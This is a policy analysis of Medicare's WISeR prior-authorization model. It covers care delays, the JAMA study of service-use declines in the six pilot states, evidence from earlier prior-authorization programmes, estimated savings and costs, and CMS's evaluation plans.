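Many of the worst problems came from starting the model too early. Innovaccer lacked a working portal, Zyter was not sending letters, and both Virtix and Innovaccer had underestimated how many cases they would receive. Companies can fix these problems, and Innovaccer has fixed some of them. CMS is partly to blame because it went ahead despite Innovaccer's warning. A delay of a few months might have spared patients much of this without any other change to the model.

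Even if every portal worked, a fault in any exchange between the doctor, the contractor and the MAC could still hold up a request. Innovaccer acknowledged in August that its reviews of completed treatment depended on "airtight data exchange". Adding companies and gaining experience can make these exchanges more reliable, but the model will always require them.

The division of work can also produce contradictory decisions. According to Howie, a doctor in central Washington reported that Virtix had approved a treatment but the company handling the claim then refused to pay it. Medicare's rules allow this if, for instance, the doctor bills incorrectly, so it may not have been either company's mistake. Still, the approval did not give the doctor the certainty that CMS presents as one of the model's benefits.

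When a contractor misses the deadline, CMS can demand a corrective plan or withhold money, but neither gives the patient a decision. Edgerly was no closer to getting the injection on the fourth day, after the deadline had passed. A rule that treated requests as approved when the decision was late would protect patients directly, but Medicare might pay for some care it should not. The rule would also give contractors a stronger reason to hire enough reviewers, whom they have to pay for themselves.

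Staffing problems are harder to classify. Underestimating demand in January is a launch mistake, but a company still missing deadlines in summer may have decided that more staff are not worth the cost. The order to Virtix came late enough to make that a reasonable suspicion, though the company could also have had trouble finding qualified reviewers.

If CMS expanded the model, the harm from delays would depend on which services it added. CMS's internal plan from June 2025 includes ideas for services that reviewers would have to consider "on a more urgent or emergent basis", including air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans. CMS has not adopted these ideas, and it kept cancer care and emergencies out of the first list of services. Most complaints so far concern injections for pain, where a three-week delay leaves patients in pain for three more weeks. For some cancers, a delay that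 long could allow the disease to progress.

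## Whether the model reduces wasteful care

The delays would be easier to justify if the reviews spared patients unnecessary treatment. One study has measured how the model affects the amount of care people receive: Neprash and Barnett's *Changes in Service Use Following the Introduction of AI-Enabled Prior Authorization in Medicare*, a research letter (a short report of results) that JAMA published in October 2026. Use of the reviewed services fell well below what trends elsewhere would predict, but the study does not show that the missing care was wasteful.

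### How the study measured the change

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett, a physician at Brown University, used Epic Cosmos, a national database of more than 300 million patient records. They compared monthly use of the reviewed services in the six WISeR states with use in the other states and the District of Columbia from January 2024 through June 2026. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures funded the work, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026).

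The other states show roughly what would have happened in the six states without WISeR. Researchers call this method difference-in-differences because it compares the change in one group with the change in another. Comparing 2026 with 2025 in the six states alone would have been misleading, because use of a treatment can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the model.

Suppose doctors in the WISeR states gave 1,000 injections a month before the model began, and so did doctors in the comparison states. Afterwards, the monthly count falls to 930 in the WISeR states and rises to 1,140 in the others. If the WISeR states had followed the same trend as the others, their count would also have risen to 1,140. Their actual count is 210 injections, or 18%, below that expected number, even though it fell by only 70.

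Those percentages are the study's actual figures for epidural steroid injections, which Levin-Scherz reproduces. The table uses the same arithmetic for the other services.

| Services | Change in WISeR states | Change elsewhere | Shortfall from these raw changes | Study's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% | 18% | 15% |
| Other reviewed services | −22% | −4% | 19% | About 20% |
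| Services CMS planned to review but did not | −2% | +5% | 7% | No significant change |

The study's estimates differ slightly from the raw shortfalls, presumably because its statistical model uses each month's data instead of two averages. Levin-Scherz describes the falls as statistically significant, meaning chance alone is unlikely to explain them. Neither that article nor the two universities' summaries give margins of error, so it is unclear whether the injections really fell by less than the other services.

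### How reliable the estimate is

Two-thirds of the gap for injections comes from growth in other states, not from a fall in the WISeR states. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that use in the six states would have grown just as fast without the model.

As a check, Neprash and Barnett looked at services that CMS had planned to review but then held back. If some other trend were reducing care in the six states, it should have reduced these services too. The University of Minnesota says they did not decline, which supports the conclusion that prior authorization caused the fall in the services that were reviewed.

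The check is useful but not decisive. The raw figures still show a 7% shortfall for the unreviewed services, and these procedures are uncommon, so a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance. If whatever caused this shortfall also reduced use of the reviewed services, the model's own effect would be nearer 13% for both groups. But WISeR may have caused part of the 7% itself, since a refused steroid injection can delay the spinal operation that CMS held back from review, as one Seattle patient's doctor warned.

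Levin-Scherz says the study's data are not restricted to Medicare patients, but the University of Minnesota, where Neprash works, says the comparison covered patients in traditional Medicare. The university is more likely to be right about its own researcher's study. If Levin-Scherz is right, the effect on Medicare patients was probably larger than the study's estimate, because the figures would include many people whose care WISeR does not affect.

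The six states' combined rate of these procedures was close to average in 2024, although Levin-Scherz also says their rates were chronically high. That would weaken the study, since unusually high rates often fall on their own. KFF found that the six states had 19.3% of the people in traditional Medicare in 2024 and 19.7% of those who received a listed service. Arizona's rate was high, at 43 users per 1,000 people, and Washington's was low, at 24.

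The database also draws only on hospitals and clinics that use one company's records software, so it probably misses many small practices. Those practices have fewer staff to handle requests, so their patients may have lost more care than the study measured. The national price cut for skin substitutes could also have affected the six states more than others, if the study's group of other services includes those products.

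### Why the effect faded

Injections were about 21% below the expected level in the first quarter of 2026 and about 9% below it in the second. The other services recovered much less, from 21% below to 18% below.

The University of Minnesota suggests that contractors and clinics may have fixed early problems, or that doctors learned what the requests had to include. Barnett worries that doctors will do the extra work of prior authorization for "relatively little change in who gets care". If so, the model would eventually make doctors document injections more thoroughly without preventing many of them.

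Some of the missing injections may also have been delayed rather than cancelled. Suppose doctors normally give 1,000 injections a quarter, but gave 790 in the first quarter and 910 in the second. If 100 of those 910 went to patients left waiting from the first quarter, only 810 went to new patients. The model would then have reduced injections for new patients almost as much in the second quarter as in the first, and nearly half of the injections missing from the first quarter would only have been postponed.

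Postponement is a plausible explanation because hospitals in Washington were reporting waits of several weeks. It cannot be distinguished from the other explanations with only six months of data. A full year of data would help, because if clinics are clearing a backlog, use should temporarily rise above the expected level.

### Whether patients needed the missing care

Neprash said the key unanswered question is "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". The study counted treatments but did not examine whether each patient met Medicare's criteria, or whether people who went without treatment were in more pain, took more medication or had surgery later.

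The first-quarter figures give some reason to doubt that reviewers removed only wasteful care. Injections and a mixed group of implants and operations both fell by about 21%, but if only wasteful care had been removed, the size of each fall should have depended on how much waste there was in that service. The similarity could be a coincidence, but it could also be because late answers and missing portals held up good and bad requests alike. The later figures fit selective review somewhat better, because the changes in the two groups were no longer so similar.

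Researchers could test this with medical records, which contain much more detail than a count of procedures. They could compare the share of injection patients who met the criteria before and after the model began. If that share rose more in the six states than elsewhere, doctors were probably giving fewer injections to patients who didn't meet the criteria. Better record-keeping could also raise the share, so researchers would have to check scans and earlier treatment as well as whether a pain score was recorded.

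A patient who fails the criteria might still have benefited from the treatment. Medicare normally requires four weeks of pain before an epidural injection, but someone in severe pain may get relief from one after three weeks. Refusing that request would follow the rules, but it wouldn't show that the injection would have been useless.

The study also cannot separate the effect of refusals on the fall from the effect of doctors not requesting approval. Results from Ohio could help, because the contractor there planned to approve every request at first. If use in Ohio still fell early in the year, refusals were probably not the main reason. Doctors there may have stopped requesting approval, or their patients may have been waiting for paperwork. The universities' summaries give only combined figures for the six states. Separate figures would be especially useful for Ohio and for Washington,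 where the contractor refused more than half of requests.

### What happened with ambulance rides

The best evidence that prior authorization can save Medicare money comes from its programme for repeated, scheduled ambulance rides. *Evaluation of Prior Authorization in Medicare Nonemergent Ambulance Transport* (Contreary, Asher and Coopersmith, 2022) compared eight states and the District of Columbia, where the programme began, with 13 similar states. The study built on an analysis the three had prepared for CMS. From 2012 to 2019, it followed about 1.7 million people with kidney failure or severe pressure ulcers, the two groups that used most of these rides.

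| Outcome, per person per year | Change linked to the programme | Relative to the earlier average |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the rides | −$1,136 | −77% |
| Total Medicare spending | −$1,530 | −2.4% |
| Chance of an unplanned hospital admission | −1.5 percentage points | −2.6% |
| Chance of emergency dialysis, kidney failure patients only | +1.4 percentage points | +19% |

The fall in total spending matters most because it means spending on other care did not cancel out the savings on ambulances. With the margin of error, that fall was between $1,285 and $1,775. Contreary and colleagues put the total saving at about $1 billion from 2015 to 2019, while running the programme cost CMS less than $40 million a year. Medicare therefore saved at least five times what it spent, though ambulance companies and patients also had costs.

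The health results were mostly reassuring. Emergency department visits and hospital stays for complications of kidney failure both fell slightly. But emergency dialysis rose, which is worrying, especially since scheduled dialysis fell by about 1%. Some patients may have missed a session because they had no other way to get there. CMS told prospective WISeR contractors that the programme had no adverse effect on quality or access, which leaves out the rise in emergency dialysis.

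WISeR is unlikely to save as large a share of spending as the ambulance programme did. CMS began that programme in states with exceptionally heavy use, and Contreary and colleagues expected a smaller effect elsewhere. Many patients who lost the ambulance could still get to the same treatment by car or van, but a patient refused a nerve stimulator loses the treatment itself. Medicare Administrative Contractors (MACs) reviewed the ambulance requests and had no share in the savings.

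### What happened with hospital procedures

CMS also used results from its hospital outpatient programme to support WISeR. In its call for applicants, CMS said prior authorization had helped to cut six-month spending on five procedures from $51 million to $35 million between the second halves of 2019 and 2023. CMS's source, its *Prior Authorization and Pre-Claim Review Program Stats for Fiscal Year 2023* (2025), shows that these are halves of the government's fiscal year, running from April to September.

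The later statistics, for fiscal 2024, allow a fuller comparison with two other groups of procedures in the same programme. All figures cover six months.

| Procedures | Last half-year before review | Half-year in which review began | April to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyelid surgery, botulinum toxin injections and three others | $48 million | $22 million | $38 million |
| One type of neck fusion, and spinal stimulators | $101 million | $89 million | $72 million |
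| Injections and nerve treatments for the small joints of the spine | $120 million | $89 million | $98 million |

The five procedures CMS chose as its example are the weakest evidence of the three. Review of these procedures began in July 2020, a few months into the Covid-19 pandemic, when hospitals had postponed many elective operations. Spending on them recovered from $22 million to $35 million within a year and then hardly changed. Traditional Medicare also had about 12% fewer members in 2024 than in 2019, which could explain nearly half of the drop in spending from $51 million to $38 million.

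The treatments for the small joints of the spine are a closer match for WISeR's steroid injections, because pain specialists often provide both. Spending on the joint treatments fell sharply when review began in July 2023. A year later it had partly recovered but was still 18% below the earlier level. Neck fusions and stimulators kept falling for three years. None of these figures has a comparison group, so they cannot show how much of the change was due to prior authorization, but they suggest that an early fall can partly reverse.

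In the older programme, a separate contractor checks a sample of the MACs' decisions, and CMS publishes the results. In fiscal 2024 that contractor agreed with 2,293 of 2,304 decisions on hospital procedures. CMS plans to audit WISeR contractors' decisions too, and publishing those results would show how often their refusals followed the coverage rules.

### Evidence from private Medicare plans

CMS also relied on a 2022 study by Boudreau and colleagues, who found that Medicare Advantage members receive 9.2% fewer low-value services.

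Private plans' reviews may well explain part of the gap, but the comparison does not isolate prior authorization. Private plans also limit which doctors members can see, and some pay doctors in ways that discourage extra services. People choose which branch of Medicare to join, so the two groups may differ in health and in how much care they want. The figure also reflects methods that many private plans used over years, so it is a poor guide to what six new contractors can do with 13 groups of services.

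Private drug plans provide a counter-example. *Association of Formulary Prior Authorization Policies With Buprenorphine-Naloxone Prescriptions* examined Medicare plans that added or removed an approval requirement for an opioid addiction medicine. Removing the requirement was associated with about 24% fewer hospital admissions and 36% fewer emergency visits. Spending on drugs rose, but other health spending fell by almost ten times as much. The margins of error were wide, and the true effect on admissions could have been close to zero.

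Prior authorization saved money on ambulance rides that many patients did not need, but it may have cost money when it made an effective medicine harder to get. WISeR's list probably includes both unnecessary and effective care. A steroid injection can be wasteful for one patient with back pain and useful for another with a trapped nerve, so the results depend on how well reviewers tell those patients apart.

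### What the savings could be worth

According to KFF, traditional Medicare spent $2.0 billion nationwide in 2024 on the listed services, excluding skin substitutes. The six states' share would be about $400 million. If spending fell by the same 15% to 20% as use, Medicare would save $60 million to $80 million a year before any costs. With the second quarter's declines of 9% to 18%, it would save about $35 million to $70 million. These rough estimates assume that use of expensive services fell as much as use of cheap ones.

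Several costs reduce that saving:

- **Contractors' fees.** If every missing treatment were a refusal that stood, the 25% fees would take roughly a quarter of the total. They would take less if doctors simply stopped asking. Some fees could bring no saving at all, because a patient may still get the treatment months after a refusal that earned the contractor a fee.
- **Other treatment.** A patient who does not get an injection may need physical therapy, more medication or surgery. Neprash and Barnett did not measure spending on these.
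- **Administration.** Medicare pays the MACs to forward requests and process the decisions, and CMS has to supervise the contractors.

Medicare's accounts do not include doctors' own costs. Jeb Shepard of the Washington State Medical Association told The Spokesman-Review that the process was an "administrative headache". The paper reported that tracking requests and fixing problems could take extra hours, but it did not give a dollar estimate.

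Savings of $35 million to $80 million come to between $170 and $385 for each of the roughly 207,500 people who received a listed service in the six states in 2024. If the extra work for clinics and the time patients lose cost more than that per person, the model would cost the country more than it saves Medicare, before counting any effect on health. A request that software approves in minutes should cost far less than $170, but one that involves two refusals, a conversation between doctors and a wasted five-hour drive could easily cost more.

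The health effects could change this calculation in either direction. Avoiding an operation might prevent an infection, which could be worth far more than the review fee, while a month of severe pain is a serious harm even if Medicare pays nothing for it. KFF expected the model's first-year impact to be modest, and these sums are small next to Medicare's total budget. Expansion could make both the savings and the costs much larger.

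### How CMS plans to evaluate the model

CMS has promised an independent, federally funded evaluation of the total cost and quality of care. Contractors must cooperate with surveys, interviews and site visits. CMS will use the results in deciding whether the model meets the legal test for expansion. Measuring total cost is right because it would include the cost of the treatments patients receive instead, which the contractors' payment formula leaves out.

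The plans for measuring quality are weaker. CMS said it could not feasibly assess quality separately for every service, partly because some have no validated measure. It proposed tracking broader signs of harm instead, including emergency visits, unplanned hospital stays and deaths. Those measures suited ambulance rides to dialysis, because missing a session can quickly become dangerous. They are much less likely to detect the harm that WISeR patients have described, such as being unable to walk or leave the house for a month.

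CMS may also track later surgery and pain prescriptions, which should reveal some untreated pain, but not in patients who endure it without seeking more care. CMS plans to survey patients and doctors about how easy the process was and how clearly contractors explained their decisions. If it also asked patients about pain and mobility, and asked again several months after a refusal, it would identify many of those who endure pain without seeking care.

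Averages could also hide harm to particular groups. Bair (2026) warned in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* that badly run prior authorization can create inequities that are "hard to see and harder to reverse". Rural patients and patients at small practices are obvious groups to examine separately, because their clinics are less likely to have staff who can pursue a refused request.

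CMS had published no results by late October, when the University of Minnesota described the JAMA study as the first evidence of the model's effects. The official evaluators should be able to learn more than Neprash and Barnett did, because CMS can link contractors' decisions to Medicare claims. They could follow patients whose requests a contractor refused and see who later got the same treatment, who got a different one and who ended up in hospital. Patients whose doctors never sent a request would be harder to find, but they may be the largest group affected if the model works mainly by discouraging requests.
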